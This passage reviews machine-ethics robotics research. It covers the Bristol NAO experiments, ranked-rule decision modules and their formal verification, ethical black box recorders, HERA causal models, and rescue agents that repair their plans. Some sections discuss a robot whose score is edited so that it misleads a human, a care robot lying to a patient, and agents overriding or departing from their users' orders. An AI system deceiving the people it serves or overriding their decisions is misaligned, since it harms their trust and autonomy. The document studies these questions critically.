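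Cave, Nyrup and colleagues (2018), in *Motivations and Risks of Machine Ethics*, reach a similar view. They take the shell-game result seriously and accept that ethical reasoning may be especially easy to corrupt, but they point out that machines without it can be corrupted too, and that adding it might make some systems more resilient. They also include coding errors among the causes, so corruption can happen without an attack. Formal verification like that of 2015 could catch an error such as a wrong sign before release, though it would not stop somebody from changing the code afterwards.

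Cave and colleagues measure how much ethical reasoning a machine does by the difficulty of the ethical problem it has to solve. A system that infers a patient's blood sugar from video and offers insulin when the blood sugar reaches a set level solves a hard factual problem but a trivial ethical one. By this measure, the shell-game robot does almost no ethical reasoning, because it takes the action with the best predicted result for the human. The experiment therefore shows how easily somebody can replace a robot's goal, but it is much weaker evidence of how easily somebody could corrupt a robot that has to weigh several duties.

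Ethical robots of the Bristol type carry some extra risk because their evaluating layer can impose actions as well as block them. If a hacker corrupted a layer that could only veto, the layer might let harmful proposals through, but it could not generate any. A rescue robot must be able to abandon its task and act on another person, and a hacker who changed how it scores actions would control that ability. The shell-game robot could also influence the human by pointing, which a robot built only to avoid collisions has no reason to do.

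Engineers can limit the damage by keeping some safety functions outside the score. Both NAOs stopped half a metre from each other regardless of the evaluation, so the aggressive robot could mislead the human but would not have walked into it. Poulsen, in the reply to critics, recommends a similar order of priority for care robots. His example is an autonomous wheelchair that lets an impatient user steer but takes back control if the user is about to hit something. To cause a collision, an attacker would have to defeat the collision avoidance as well as edit the score. Vanderelst and Winfield do not include this safeguard in their list of remedies. It would not prevent all misuse, and it would not stop a robot from giving bad advice.

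### Should anyone build ethical robots?

Winfield made an early case for building ethical robots in *Ethical robots* (2013), an article on the robotics news site Robohub. Two years earlier he had written that robots could not be ethical, and he credits Michael Fisher with persuading him to reconsider. He now argued that roboticists had a duty to try to build moral machines and that the benefits far outweighed the hazards. When he asked whether this would open a Pandora's box, the hazard he had in mind was that people might think such robots deserved rights. He didn't mention that the robots could be turned against their users.

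Two ethicists at Delft, van Wynsberghe and Robbins, doubted the benefits of building machines that reason morally without human input. In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (2018), they examined the reasons researchers had given for building such machines. They rejected the claim that these machines are inevitable, arguing that a machine can be in a morally charged situation without having a moral role. For example, lives depend on Corti, a program that listens to emergency calls for signs of a heart attack, but it only advises the human operator, who makes the decision.

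Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also reject the argument that robots need ethics to avoid hurting people. Lifts have sensors that stop the doors from closing on passengers, and lawnmowers have guards over their blades, but nobody thinks either needs moral reasoning. If a robot is too complex to predict, its makers can restrict where it operates. They also question whether a machine should overrule its user to prevent misuse, describing a woman who tries to escape a violent partner by car after drinking, but whose car detects the alcohol and will not start. They conclude that the burden of proof lies with those who want to build moral machines, and call for a moratorium on selling robots said to reason ethically.

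In *Making Moral Machines*, Formosa and Ryan reply that safety is not enough in three kinds of case. A safe robot won't push anyone into a river, but it also won't rescue someone who is drowning. A robot that allocates scarce medicine has to weigh one patient's safety against another's. And a robot that makes a patient take her medicine may keep her safe while ignoring her right to refuse. They don't think every machine needs moral reasoning, and give toasters as an example of machines that don't. They think it becomes useful when a machine faces such cases and a human can't decide, for instance because there is no time.

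In the reply by Poulsen and colleagues, the philosopher Fabio Fossa gives the further example of a robot that keeps feeding a weak but clear-headed patient, without physically hurting her, after she has decided to stop eating. Susan and Michael Anderson, who also contributed to the reply, describe a robot that rightly pushes a child over, harming him a little, to stop him from running in front of a car.

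These examples show that preventing physical harm isn't all that matters, but they don't show that the robot has to do the moral reasoning, because its designers could often settle the question in advance. Cave and colleagues offer a better test of when a machine should reason about ethics. Ethical reasoning becomes useful when the machine will meet an open-ended range of morally different situations and nobody can write a specific rule that covers them all. An automated factory may be very complicated, but a fixed rule is enough if the only moral requirement is to stop the machines when somebody walks in. A care robot that balances health against autonomy might meet the test, but the shell-game robot does not, since its designers knew the right answer to every trial.

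By 2019, Winfield's case for building explicitly ethical robots was mainly scientific. He agreed with van Wynsberghe and Robbins that such robots were not inevitable, and he no longer expected them to increase public trust. But he thought that building simple models of moral behaviour could teach researchers things that are hard to learn from human subjects. For example, he concluded from the robot that dithered between two proxy humans that it is a mistake to expect robots to resolve ethical dilemmas better than people.

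Van Wynsberghe and Robbins doubt that such work can explain human morality, which depends not only on principles but also on emotion, evolutionary history and irrelevant details of the situation. This is a fair objection to treating the NAO as a model of a moral person, because its software represents none of these. It applies less to Winfield's narrower question of what machinery a robot needs to produce simple ethical behaviour.

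Winfield also argues that such behaviour is more than safety. In his example, if you stop a distracted child from walking into a hole in the pavement, you keep her safe, but you also act morally, because you do it out of care for her. He says a robot has no intentions but can embody the good intentions of its designers. However, the sensor on a lift door embodies its designers' concern for passengers in the same way, so this argument doesn't separate an ethical robot from a safe one. The argument does fit the shell game well, because whoever changes that one line replaces the designers' intentions with their own and leaves the rest of the robot unchanged.

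The two sides disagree less than their arguments suggest. Winfield calls the proposed moratorium premature because only a handful of laboratory prototypes exist and commercial development has not begun. If such robots ever became practical, he would want public consultation first and then stricter regulation than for other robots. The moratorium would still allow research, including the experiments he values. Its weakness is that it applies to robots claimed to have ethical reasoning skills, so a manufacturer could comply by dropping the word "ethical" from its advertising and sell a robot with the same predictions and the same editable score.

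## 2019: Ranked rules replace the single score

The NAO's desirability score was easy to edit but hard to inspect. In 2019, Paul Bremner and Alan Winfield in Bristol, working with Louise Dennis and Michael Fisher, replaced the score with a short list of rules in a fixed order of priority. They also added a recorder that logs how the robot applies the rules.

### Two problems with a single number

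Bremner and colleagues accept that a robot can calculate a single score quickly and that engineers can tune the robot's behaviour by adjusting a few parameters. They gave up the score because it was hard to explain and verify.

If one action scores 0.62 and another 0.25, the robot clearly preferred the first, but an accident investigator would have to take the formula apart to find out why. Dennis and Fisher argue that people expect better explanations where ethics is involved. For example, people may accept strange routes from a satnav without a reason, but they are less likely to accept a machine that violates their privacy and can't explain why. Dennis and Fisher also think that ethical decisions are hard to express as one quantity to maximise, because they have to balance several aims. Engineers can optimise several quantities at once, but Dennis and Fisher think this would make the robot's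 decisions harder to follow and verify.

A score that can take almost any value creates far too many states for a model checker to explore. Dennis and colleagues avoided this in 2015, but only by writing a separate program and verifying that instead. Bremner and colleagues concluded that an accurate model is difficult to extract from ethical code tightly embedded in a larger Python program. They wanted to run a decision module on the robot and have software derive the model from it automatically.

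### A planner for when every option is dangerous

The new ethical layer sits between the part of the controller that chooses tasks and the part that turns them into movements. About once a second, it goes through these steps:

1. The controller proposes tasks, which in the experiments are walking to table A or walking to table B.
2. A simulation module predicts how each task would end. It reports the human's final distance from danger, the robot's final distances from danger and from its objective, how far the robot would walk, and how long it would wait at an interception point.
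3. The decision module checks whether at least one task keeps the human beyond a set distance from danger.
4. If none does, a planner proposes three places to intercept the human, and the simulation module simulates these too.
5. The decision module compares all the simulated actions and passes the best one to the controller.

The 2017 version added interception points to its options whenever the human was moving. The 2019 version adds them only when every existing option would endanger the human, similar to the feedback loop that Vanderelst and Winfield had proposed but not built. This change makes the layer easier to add to other robots. For example, a delivery robot's controller could keep generating only delivery actions, and the layer would add a rescue when one was needed.

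However, the planner can produce only one kind of rescue. It picks the earliest point on the human's predicted path that the robot can reach in time, and two equally spaced points further along. Bremner and colleagues acknowledge that this does not generalise well, and that even in their arena it probably misses the best solution. They suggest using Bayesian optimisation, a machine-learning method that samples possible plans and concentrates on the promising ones. But this method needs an overall score to optimise, so the planner would again use a single score to find candidate actions, and the ranked rules would make the final choice only among those candidates.

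The simulation is as simple as before. It assumes the human walks in a straight line to whichever object is closest to her line of travel, and that she doesn't know which objects are dangerous. Because of the second assumption, the robot always intervenes. Dennis and Fisher give an example where this would be wrong. A home-support robot might check that a smoker understands the risks, but if she does, it should leave her alone. The 2019 layer has no step for finding out what the person knows or wants.

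### How the rules compare two actions

Bremner and colleagues wrote the decision module in the beliefs, desires and intentions (BDI) style, which draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of practical reasoning. A BDI program stores facts as beliefs, and it can also have desires (long-term goals) and intentions (goals it is currently pursuing). Each rule has a condition, which the program checks against its beliefs and goals, and a body, which it executes if the condition holds. The robot's decision module needed only beliefs and rules. A typical belief is "danger is close", and the body of a typical rule adds the belief that a particular action is the current task.

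Few roboticists know the specialised languages for this style of programming, and combining two languages in one robot can introduce errors. So the researchers wrote BDIPython, a library that lets programmers write beliefs and rules in ordinary Python.

The rules compare actions by the following criteria, moving on to the next only if the earlier ones do not separate them:

1. The human's final distance from danger.
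2. The robot's final distance from the place a human ordered it to go to, if there is an order.
3. The robot's final distance from danger.
4. A tie-breaker. If the human is close to danger, the robot prefers the shorter walk, because it might fall over on the way. Otherwise, it prefers the action that gives it the longest wait at the interception point, which leaves more room for errors in the predictions.

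The first three criteria correspond to Asimov's laws, and the researchers added the fourth. As in the 2017 score, the ranking does not include the robot's own goal unless somebody has ordered the robot to pursue it.

Each of the first three criteria has a threshold, so that small changes in the sensor data don't have too much effect on what the robot does. If two actions are both good enough, they count as equal. If only one is good enough, it wins. If neither is, the better one wins. For a distance from danger $v$ and a threshold $\theta$, action $a$ therefore beats action $b$ when

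$$\min(v(a),\theta)>\min(v(b),\theta).$$

For the distance from the ordered place, where smaller is better, the condition is

$$\max(v(a),\theta)<\max(v(b),\theta).$$

Most of the experiments used thresholds of 1.5 m for the two distances from danger and 0.5 m for the distance from the ordered place.

### Three actions under the old score and the new rules

Suppose a human has ordered the robot to go to table B and is now walking towards table A, which is dangerous. She will stop 30 cm short of it. The tables are 1.5 m apart. The robot can obey, or it can block her path early or late. The distances are illustrative, and the last column applies the 2017 formula.

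| Robot's action | Human's distance from danger | Robot's distance from B | Robot's distance from danger | Old score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to B as ordered | 0.3 m | 0.5 m | 1.6 m | 0.62 |
| Block the path early | 1.8 m | 2.0 m | 1.3 m | 0.25 |
| Block the path late | 1.6 m | 1.9 m | 1.1 m | 0.25 |

With the old score, the robot obeys and the human ends up next to the danger. The score hardly distinguishes the two rescues.

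Under the new rules, the robot rules out walking to B on the first criterion. Both rescues, blocking early and blocking late, leave the human more than 1.5 m from danger, so they count as equally safe for her, and the robot compares them on the second criterion. Neither rescue brings the robot within 0.5 m of B, but blocking late leaves it slightly closer, so it blocks late. Without an order, the robot would skip the second criterion and block early, because that keeps it farther from danger.

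An order can therefore affect where the robot intercepts the human but not whether it does so, and anyone can see this from the list of criteria. The example also shows a weakness of the rules, because being 10 cm closer to B outweighs 20 cm of extra safety for the robot, even though the robot is still almost 2 m away and the 10 cm achieves nothing. The thresholds make small differences irrelevant only when both actions are good enough. When neither is, any difference can determine which action the robot chooses, even one caused by measurement noise.

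A single score could have produced the same choices. If the software measured every distance in whole centimetres and applied the thresholds first, it could multiply the human's distance from danger by 1,000,000, subtract 1,000 times the robot's distance from B, and add the robot's distance from danger. In an arena of this size, no gain on a lower criterion could outweigh a loss on a higher one. The 2017 robot would obey at the human's expense because of its particular formula, not because it used a single score. The main advantage of ranked rules is that people and model checkers can read the priorities directly.

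Dennis and Fisher also describe ETHAN, a program for unmanned aircraft that does not use a fixed ranking. In an emergency, a planner gives ETHAN possible flight plans, each labelled with any collisions or breaches of the Rules of the Air it would involve. ETHAN ranks the plans by a policy that depends on the context, so the same breach can matter more in one situation than in another. Its developers verified that it violates a principle only if all the other plans are worse. Bremner and colleagues point out that ETHAN was entirely hypothetical and written in a specialised language, whereas their own module ran on a robot.

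### Is a strict ranking still consequentialist?

Utilitarians add up gains and losses, so a very large loss to one party can outweigh a small gain to another. The ranked rules never allow this. If the human would end up within 1.5 m of the danger either way, moving her 1 cm farther from it takes priority over any amount of damage to the robot.

The rules are still consequentialist in the broad sense, because they compare actions only by their predicted outcomes. Consequentialism requires a ranking of outcomes, but the ranking doesn't have to come from a sum. Philosophers call a strict order of rules like this one lexical priority. The thresholds resemble satisficing consequentialism, in which an outcome has to be good enough instead of the best possible.

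The robot's treatment of inaction also fits this classification. In many duty-based theories, harming somebody is worse than failing to save her. The robot compares only how far the human ends up from danger, so leading her toward it would rank no lower than letting her walk to the same spot by herself.

The criterion for obedience fits consequentialism less well. It measures an outcome, the robot's distance from a place, but this outcome matters only because somebody gave an order. A consequentialist would normally ask what good it does to carry out the order, whereas the robot will walk up to a dangerous table even when this benefits nobody. Counting obedience as a good outcome in itself would remove the mismatch, but almost any duty can be turned into a consequence this way, which would leave little difference between consequentialist and duty-based theories.

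Bremner and colleagues describe duty-based ethics as judging the motives behind actions, which they say is hard to apply to machines because it requires attributing states of mind to them. That description fits only some duty-based ethics. Arkin's governor, for example, checked actions against prohibitions without considering anyone's motives. The 2019 robot is best described as using a consequentialist method with one duty built into its values.

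### The five experiments

The researchers again used two NAO robots, with the same arena size and camera tracking as in 2017. Table A was always dangerous. The proxy human walked at about 0.02 m/s and the ethical robot at about 0.04 m/s. The first four experiments repeated the 2017 tests with the tie-breakers switched off.

| Experiment | Proxy human | Ethical robot's goal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
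| 1. Self-preservation | Stands still | A, without an order | Goes to B instead |
| 2. Obedience | Stands still | A, by order | Goes to A |
| 3. Human safety | Walks to A | B, without an order | Stops the human, then goes to B |
| 4. Human safety against an order | Walks to A | A, by order | Stops the human, then goes to A |
| 5. Human safety with tie-breakers | Walks to A | B, without an order | Stops the human closer to A, then goes to B |

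In experiment 3, the robot compared five actions. Walking to either table, or to the last of the three interception points, would have let the human come closer to A than the threshold. The first and second interception points would have kept her safe, and the robot chose the first because it was farther from the danger. The simulation did not predict the robots' speeds exactly, so the target kept shifting and the ethical robot eventually approached the human from the side. It still stopped her in time because it updated its plan about once a second.

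Experiment 4 is more informative than its 2017 counterpart, in which the robot was ordered to a table it was already heading for. This time it was ordered to the dangerous table. The robot postponed the order to save the human, then carried it out at its own risk, so a single trial involved all three laws.

In experiment 5, the robot chose the second interception point because it could wait there longer, and it met the human directly on her path. Bremner and colleagues regard this as a better interception and attribute it to the waiting time combined with frequent replanning. But they had also reduced both danger thresholds from 1.5 m to 1 m because the tie-breakers would not have worked properly in such a small arena. With the old thresholds, the second point would have ranked lower on the robot's own safety, so the tie-breaker would not have applied. Because this single trial changed both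 the rules and the thresholds, it cannot show how much each contributed.

The researchers also relaxed the definition of danger from being within 1 m of table A to being within 0.5 m, to suit the arena. These thresholds also determine how close to a danger a person may come before the robot gives them priority. Bremner and colleagues acknowledge that these numbers partly determine the robot's ethics. For example, a high threshold for the robot's own danger would make it more inclined to protect itself. The thresholds have clear labels and units, unlike the slope of a sigmoid.

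Bremner and colleagues report one trial of each experiment. They describe it as representative of multiple trials with the same settings, but don't say how many trials they ran or whether any failed. The results show that the system can work, but they are even weaker evidence of how often it works than the 2017 results, which came from five trials per experiment. They did not test the tie-breaker for short walks or repeat the dilemma with two humans, which the ranking does not cover because its first criterion refers to only one human.

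### What the model checker proved

To verify the decision module, the researchers wrote software that converts its beliefs and rules into a form that the model checker AJPF can run, so engineers who use BDIPython don't have to rewrite their programs by hand to check them. The conversion requires simple code; the body of a rule, for instance, cannot contain loops or "if" statements.

They checked the module for the case in which a human has given an order. In words, the three main properties were:

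- First Law: the robot never chooses an action if another one is better for the human's safety.
- Second Law: if the robot chooses an action that leaves it farther from the ordered place than an alternative would, the alternative is worse for the human.
- Third Law: if the robot chooses an action that is more dangerous for itself than an alternative, the alternative is either worse for the human or leaves the robot farther from the ordered place.

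"Better" and "worse" here allow for the thresholds, so two actions that are both good enough count as equal.

The checker gave the module every possible set of answers to questions like "is action 1 better for the human than action 2?" and examined which action the module chose. It did this without simulating any robots. It finished each proof in under a minute on a desktop computer when there were two actions, but with three it still hadn't finished after a week, when the researchers stopped it.

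Counting the possible answers shows why. The belief that danger is close can be true or false. On each of the three main criteria, either action can be better or they can be equal, and the tie-breaker favours one of the two. Two actions therefore have $2\times 3^3\times 2=108$ combinations. Three actions form three pairs, which gives $2\times(3^3\times 2)^3=314{,}928$.

Many of these combinations are impossible, such as those where action 1 is safer than action 2, action 2 is safer than action 3, and action 3 is safer than action 1. Bremner and colleagues excluded such circular rankings by assuming that all the comparisons are transitive. They also assumed that two actions can never each be preferable to the other. The checker could then complete the proofs for three actions.

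| Property | Two actions | Three actions, with the added assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| First Law | 43 s | 64 h 10 min |
| Second Law | 48 s | 72 h 33 min |
| Third Law | 52 s | 76 h 19 min |
| States explored for each | 1,192 | 1,708,076 |

A further proof, which took about three days, showed that the robot always eventually chooses one of the three actions. Without the assumptions, the checker quickly found a counterexample, because circular comparisons leave no best action and the module then selects nothing.

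The assumptions are reasonable. Comparing distances can't produce a circle, and the thresholds don't change this. In their supplementary material, the researchers also assume that no two actions share the same distance or time, since a tie could leave the robot unable to choose. Exact ties should be rare with real measurements, but a deployed robot would need a rule for them. Bremner and colleagues also describe a way to monitor assumptions like these while a robot is running, so it can react if it enters a situation the proof doesn't cover.

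A bigger limitation is that the proofs took the results of the comparisons as given. The researchers did not verify the code that calculates those results from distances and thresholds. If that code mistakenly rated the action leaving the human closer to danger as better, all three proofs would still succeed and the robot would choose the worst action for her. This mistake is easy to make. The accepted manuscript's formal definition of the comparison has its inequalities reversed, although the description in words is correct. The robot's behaviour in the trials suggests that its code had them the right way round.

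The proofs also cover fewer actions than the robot compared. Bremner and colleagues argue that three are enough because the planner adds three, but in experiment 3 the robot chose among five because the two tables stayed on the list. The conclusion probably still holds, since the module is designed to select an action only if it beats every other one, however many there are, but the model checker did not establish this for five actions.

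The researchers call the result "believed to be the first formally verified ethical robot", and add in a footnote that this refers to a simple laboratory scenario. They verified only the part of the robot that applies the ranking. As in 2015, the proofs do not cover the robot's predictions or the numbers its designers chose. They also do not cover the new planner. Bremner and colleagues accept this limit in general terms, saying that verification can show that a robot acts for the right reasons but cannot guarantee that it does the right thing.

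### The ethical black box

The new layer also included an ethical black box, an idea that Winfield and Marina Jirotka, a computer scientist at Oxford, had proposed in 2017 and named after the flight recorder in an aircraft. According to *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017), the device was originally meant to record the internal states of the robot's ethical reasoning just before an accident, so that an investigator could discover exactly why the robot made a wrong decision.

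The 2019 version logs the robots' positions, every action the layer considered, and the predicted distances and times for each action. It also logs the beliefs in each cycle, the rule the module executed, and the result of each comparison. Bremner and colleagues took their accounts of the robot's decisions directly from these logs, including their report that the robot in experiment 3 preferred the first interception point because it was farther from danger.

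The log contains material for the justifications Moor wanted from ethical machines, but people need access to it and still have to turn it into an explanation. Bremner and colleagues note that companies with recorders in their partly autonomous vehicles had so far let only their own experts examine the data, and argue that outsiders should be able to as well.

Winfield and Jirotka developed the idea further in RoboTIPS, a five-year research project on responsible robots. *What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (2020) describes early design work for a recorder in an assisted-living home. According to *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020), the device would save only the most recent data and overwrite the rest, as aircraft and car recorders do. Aircraft recorders typically keep 17 to 25 hours of data, and car recorders keep as little as 30 seconds. Winfield reports in *A draft open standard for an Ethical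 Black Box* (Robohub, 2022) that the project then built and tested models for an e-puck and another robot, MIRO.

The draft standard, *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022), specifies a recorder for any robot designed to interact with people, whether or not it has an ethical layer. Winfield and colleagues call the recorder "ethical" because they consider it irresponsible to deploy such robots without one, so the name no longer implies that the device records ethical reasoning.

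The draft defines three types of record. The first identifies the robot, its manufacturer and a responsible person. The second tracks how many records the device holds and when it wrote the oldest and newest. The third, which makes up most of the data, covers the robot's operation and can include motor positions, sensor readings, camera images, sound clips, spoken commands and decisions. The draft suggests, as a default, recording movements and short-range sensors every 2 seconds, images every 10 seconds, and commands as they occur.

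This records much less about ethical decisions than the 2019 log. The field for decisions is optional, so a robot could comply with the draft without recording any. If used, the field contains a numerical code for the chosen action and, optionally, a reason. In the draft's example, a wheeled robot turns left, and the reason is "obstacle detected". The draft has no dedicated field for actions the robot considered and rejected, though a manufacturer could put them in a custom field. Without them, an investigator could learn that a robot stood still while somebody fell, but not whether it had predicted the fall or could have prevented it.

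Manufacturers also choose their own decision codes, so an investigator would need each company's key to read them. This weakens one of the main arguments for a common standard, that it would make accidents easier to investigate. This approach may be a sensible compromise for a first draft, since most social robots have no list of simulated alternatives to record.

The draft also leaves two of its aims in conflict. Data may flow only from the robot to the recorder, so that the recorder can't affect the robot's behaviour. But Winfield and colleagues want the recorder to help robots answer questions like "Why did you just do that?", and they concede in a footnote that this would require a robot to read its own recorder. A separate program could read the recorder and answer such questions without passing anything back to the robot's controller.

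The researchers presented the standard to robotics experts and policymakers at a parliamentary group's roundtable in February 2022, according to the Responsible Technology Institute's *The Open Standard on the Ethical Black Box for robots*. They published it as version 0.1, invited comments, and hoped regulators would eventually require ethical black box recorders.

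## 2017–2026: Predicting outcomes with causal models, task planners and learned simulators

The 2019 robot applied clear rules to crude, straight-line predictions of movement. It could not predict that a patient would believe a lie, that one victim could wait while the robot fetched another, or that a gripper would crush a bag of crisps. Since 2017, other groups have predicted outcomes with causal graphs, task planners, and simulators that learn from recorded robot movements.

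### HERA: consequences as a causal graph

Simulating movement can't reveal a loss of privacy either. Dennis and Fisher suggest that simulating how information spreads might reveal one on social media, but they doubt it would work for a small group such as a patient's family and health workers.

Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel (2017), in *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*, represent such consequences directly. HERA ("hybrid ethical reasoning agents") is a software library that determines which actions various ethical principles permit in a given situation. The situation is described by a causal agency model, which lists the available actions, their possible consequences and the causal links between them. The model also gives each consequence a whole-number utility and states what the agent intends by each action. Every variable in the model is either true or false, and the causal links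 never form a loop, so the software can start from an action and work out all its consequences in order.

In one of their examples, a care robot has failed to persuade the elderly Mr Smith to exercise. It could tell him, falsely, that it will be sent to the junkyard if he doesn't. The model of this lie is a chain:

$$\text{lie}\rightarrow\text{false belief}\rightarrow\text{motivation}\rightarrow\text{exercise}\rightarrow\text{health}.$$

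The false belief has a utility of −1, being healthy +5, and being unhealthy −5. Three principles give three different verdicts:

- The utilitarian principle compares total utilities. Lying scores −1 + 5 = 4 and not lying scores −5, so the robot must lie.
- The Pareto principle forbids an action only if some alternative is better in at least one respect and worse in none. Lying gives Mr Smith a false belief and not lying costs him his health, so the robot may do either.
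- The principle of double effect accepts a bad consequence as a side effect of doing good, but not as the means. It forbids the lie.

HERA checks double effect with five conditions. The action itself must not be bad, the agent must not intend anything bad, it must intend something good, no bad consequence may be a means to a good one, and the direct consequences must be good on balance. The lie fails only the condition about means. To test it, the software keeps the lie in the model but sets "false belief" to false and recalculates the rest. Mr Smith is then no longer motivated and does not become healthy, so the false belief was the means to his health.

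The Bristol simulators could not have made this distinction, because they output only everyone's final position. However, the verdict depends on how the designer draws the causal graph. If the designer had made motivation a direct effect of the robot's words, and the false belief a separate effect, the same test would have classed the belief as a side effect, and the doctrine of double effect would have permitted the lie.

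Another of their dilemmas shows that the definition of a cause matters too. A boat will sink and drown all four people on board unless the crew throws the heaviest person into the sea. HERA's version of double effect permits this. Under its definition, something is a cause only if the effect would not have happened without it. The heaviest person would have drowned anyway, so throwing him overboard doesn't count as causing his death. More elaborate definitions exist for such cases, but Lindner and colleagues considered them unnecessary here.

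They give several reasons for using more than one principle, including that more people will probably accept an action that passes several, and that the robot can hesitate and ask a human when the principles disagree. This makes sense for a robot that gives advice. Using several principles would not have helped the e-puck that dithered between two proxy humans, because HERA outputs a set of verdicts and something else still has to choose the action.

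HERA can also represent uncertainty about values. In a deliberately absurd example, the robot starts by assigning a probability of 25% to each combination of baking a cake being good or bad and killing three people being good or bad. In its model, people are four times as likely to praise something if it is good than if it is bad, and four times as likely to condemn something if it is bad than if it is good. After the robot sees somebody praise a cake and somebody condemn a killing, it raises the probability that cakes are good and killing is bad to 64%.

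The robot still assigns a 20% probability to killing being permissible under the utilitarian principle and 36% under the Pareto principle. The Pareto figure is higher because this principle ignores how bad something is. If cakes and killing were both bad, each option would avoid one bad thing, so the principle would permit both.

Causal graphs therefore aren't limited to physical harm, but a person has to write them. Nallur sees this as an important weakness, because the robot cannot revise its graph when it meets new information or a new environment. In the cake example, only the values change, and Lindner and colleagues leave uncertainty about causes to future work. Unlike the Bristol simulators, HERA can't predict the outcome of a new arrangement of people and hazards. The lie works because the graph was written that way, but a real Mr Smith might not believe the robot.

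### Immanuel talks to people about lying

Lindner and colleagues built HERA into Immanuel, a 3D-printed talking robot head. Immanuel can explain a verdict by naming the condition that an action violates, for example that lying would use a bad means. *Extracting Reasons for Moral Judgments* describes a later addition that calculates which facts are sufficient for a verdict and which are necessary. In Mr Smith's case, three facts are together sufficient for the double-effect verdict: the false belief is bad, health is good, and the false belief brings about health.

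In *Discussions About Lying With An Ethical Reasoning Robot* (Lindner, Wächter and Bentzen, 2017), participants talked with the robot Immanuel about whether lying is permissible in a given situation. Immanuel first said it was unsure, then disagreed with whatever view the participant held, and finally asked for a justification. Participants who leaned towards utilitarian judgments were more certain of their view at the start, but the difference was gone by the end. People of both leanings argued for and against lying.

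*An Explorative Comparison of Blame Attributions to Companion Robots* (Wächter and Lindner, 2018) then asked 30 students how much blame robots deserve for their choices. Immanuel told each student four stories about its "colleagues", including the one about Mr Smith. The table shows the median blame ratings (higher means more blame).

| Story | Choice classed as utilitarian | Blame | Alternative | Blame |
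|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mr Smith won't exercise | Lie to him | 35 | Don't lie | 10 |
| A child wants to see a film that the parent has forbidden | Allow it | 80 | Forbid it | 0 |
| A cashier gives a shopping robot €10 too much | Donate the money to an orphanage | 70 | Give it back | 0 |
| A runaway train will kill four miners | Divert it, killing one | 30 | Do nothing | 50 |

Only the differences for the film and the cashier were statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Wächter and Lindner add up the medians and get 215 points of blame for a utilitarian robot and 60 for a rule-following robot. They conclude that companion robots may do better with rules or values than with utilitarian calculation, and cite the Bristol e-pucks as an example of the utilitarian approach.

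This conclusion depends on what they count as utilitarian. The film and cashier stories contribute 150 of the 215 points. They concede that a utilitarian might be indifferent in the cashier's story, since the amount of money is the same either way. But the cashier would have to cover the loss himself, and a parent who found out about the film might stop trusting the robot. A utilitarian who counted these consequences could return the money and forbid the film, which would reduce the total to 65, close to the rule-following robot's. The study is therefore better evidence that people dislike robots that break agreements than that they dislike robots that consider consequences.

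The experiment also didn't test HERA's reasoning. The experimenter sat behind the participants and triggered recorded sentences, while the participants believed that Immanuel was leading the conversation.

According to the University of Edinburgh's *Machine Ethics Part II*, the HERA library is now available in Python and Prolog, and its tutorials cover planning as well as single decisions.

### A rescue agent that repairs its plan

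*Moral Rebel Agents* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2026) studies when an agent should depart from the task its user gave it. The agent drives a simulated rescue vehicle on a grid. The user tells it to save a particular victim, but it may pass others on the way. It can carry two people at a time and rescues them by delivering them to a safe haven in the corner of the grid.

The agent plans with a hierarchical task network, which breaks a task such as "rescue John" into smaller ones until only executable steps remain, such as moving one square or picking somebody up. This produces an ordered list of steps $[t_1,t_2,\dots,t_n]$. While carrying out the list, the agent can repair it to include rescuing another victim.

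The utilitarian version of the repair rule works as follows. When the next step is a movement and the vehicle has room, the agent looks for a waiting victim $v$ within five squares who is not already on its list and not inside a hazard zone, such as an area of fire or flooding. It then predicts the state $s'$ in which it has driven to $v$ and picked them up, and compares it with the current state $s$ using this score:

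$$U=100\,(\text{rescued})+50\,(\text{carried})-100\,(\text{dead})-\text{hazard exposure}-\text{time}.$$

If $U(s')>U(s)$, the agent changes its list to

$$[\text{go to }v,\ \text{pick up }v,\ c_1,\dots,c_m],$$

where the steps $c_1$ to $c_m$ resume the search for the assigned victim, if that is still appropriate, and return to the haven.

A detour of five ordinary moves loses the agent five points for time, while picking up a victim earns it 50, so it will accept almost any detour. It would also lose points if the assigned victim died because of the detour, but the prediction stops at the pick-up, usually before the death.

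Muñoz-Avila and colleagues compare five agents. The "amoral" agent just carries out its assignment by the shortest route. The utilitarian agent adds the repair rule. The "deontic" agent makes no detours for other victims but replaces any step that would break a norm by taking it into a hazard zone. The utilitarian-deontic agent makes detours for other victims and avoids hazards. The "dutiful" agent does the same, but makes at most one detour per mission, and only if it could still reach the assigned victim in time.

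In one example, the user assigns the agent to rescue John, but Sheila is closer. The utilitarian agent drives through hazards to fetch Sheila and misses John's deadline. The utilitarian-deontic agent takes a safe route to Sheila but also misses the deadline. The dutiful agent works out that it can't save John if it fetches Sheila first, so it goes to John, then picks up a third victim, Max.

They ran each agent on 1,000 random grids of 20 by 20 squares, each with five victims and five hazard zones of 4 by 4 squares. Every victim had to be picked up within 45 time units. In one condition, entering a hazardous square took six time units instead of one. In the other, it took no extra time but still broke the norm. The table shows how often each agent saved the assigned victim.

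| Agent | Makes detours | Avoids hazards | Protects the assigned rescue | Saved, slow hazards | Saved, hazards without delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amoral | No | No | No | 72.6% | 100% |
| Utilitarian | Yes | No | No | Lowest of the five | 63.3% |
| Deontic | No | Yes | No | 81.3% | 81.1% |
| Utilitarian-deontic | Yes | Yes | No | Relatively low | 50.7% |
| Dutiful | Yes | Yes | Yes | 81.2% | 81.1% |

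With slow hazards, the dutiful agent also rescued the most victims on average. When hazards caused no delay, it rescued 1.54 victims per mission, compared with 1.36 for the utilitarian-deontic agent. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues say these results show that purely utilitarian reasoning has limitations and that keeping commitments is a separate part of moral behaviour.

The results seem to reflect mainly the effects of short-sighted prediction. A utilitarian agent that rescues fewer people than a dutiful one fails by its own standard. If it predicted the whole mission instead of only the steps up to the next pick-up, it could choose the dutiful agent's plan whenever that plan saved more people. The dutiful agent's extra check also makes it look further ahead, so the experiment can't separate the value of keeping a commitment from the value of predicting further.

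The utilitarian rule may also allow the dithering seen in the Bristol experiments, because it compares a detour with the agent's current state, not with the detour already under way. If the agent is driving towards one victim and another is also within five squares, the rule as written would make it switch to the second victim, and it could switch back one step later. The dutiful agent's limit of one detour would prevent this. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues don't report whether this switching happened, but it would help to explain why both agents without the limit took much longer than the dutiful one.

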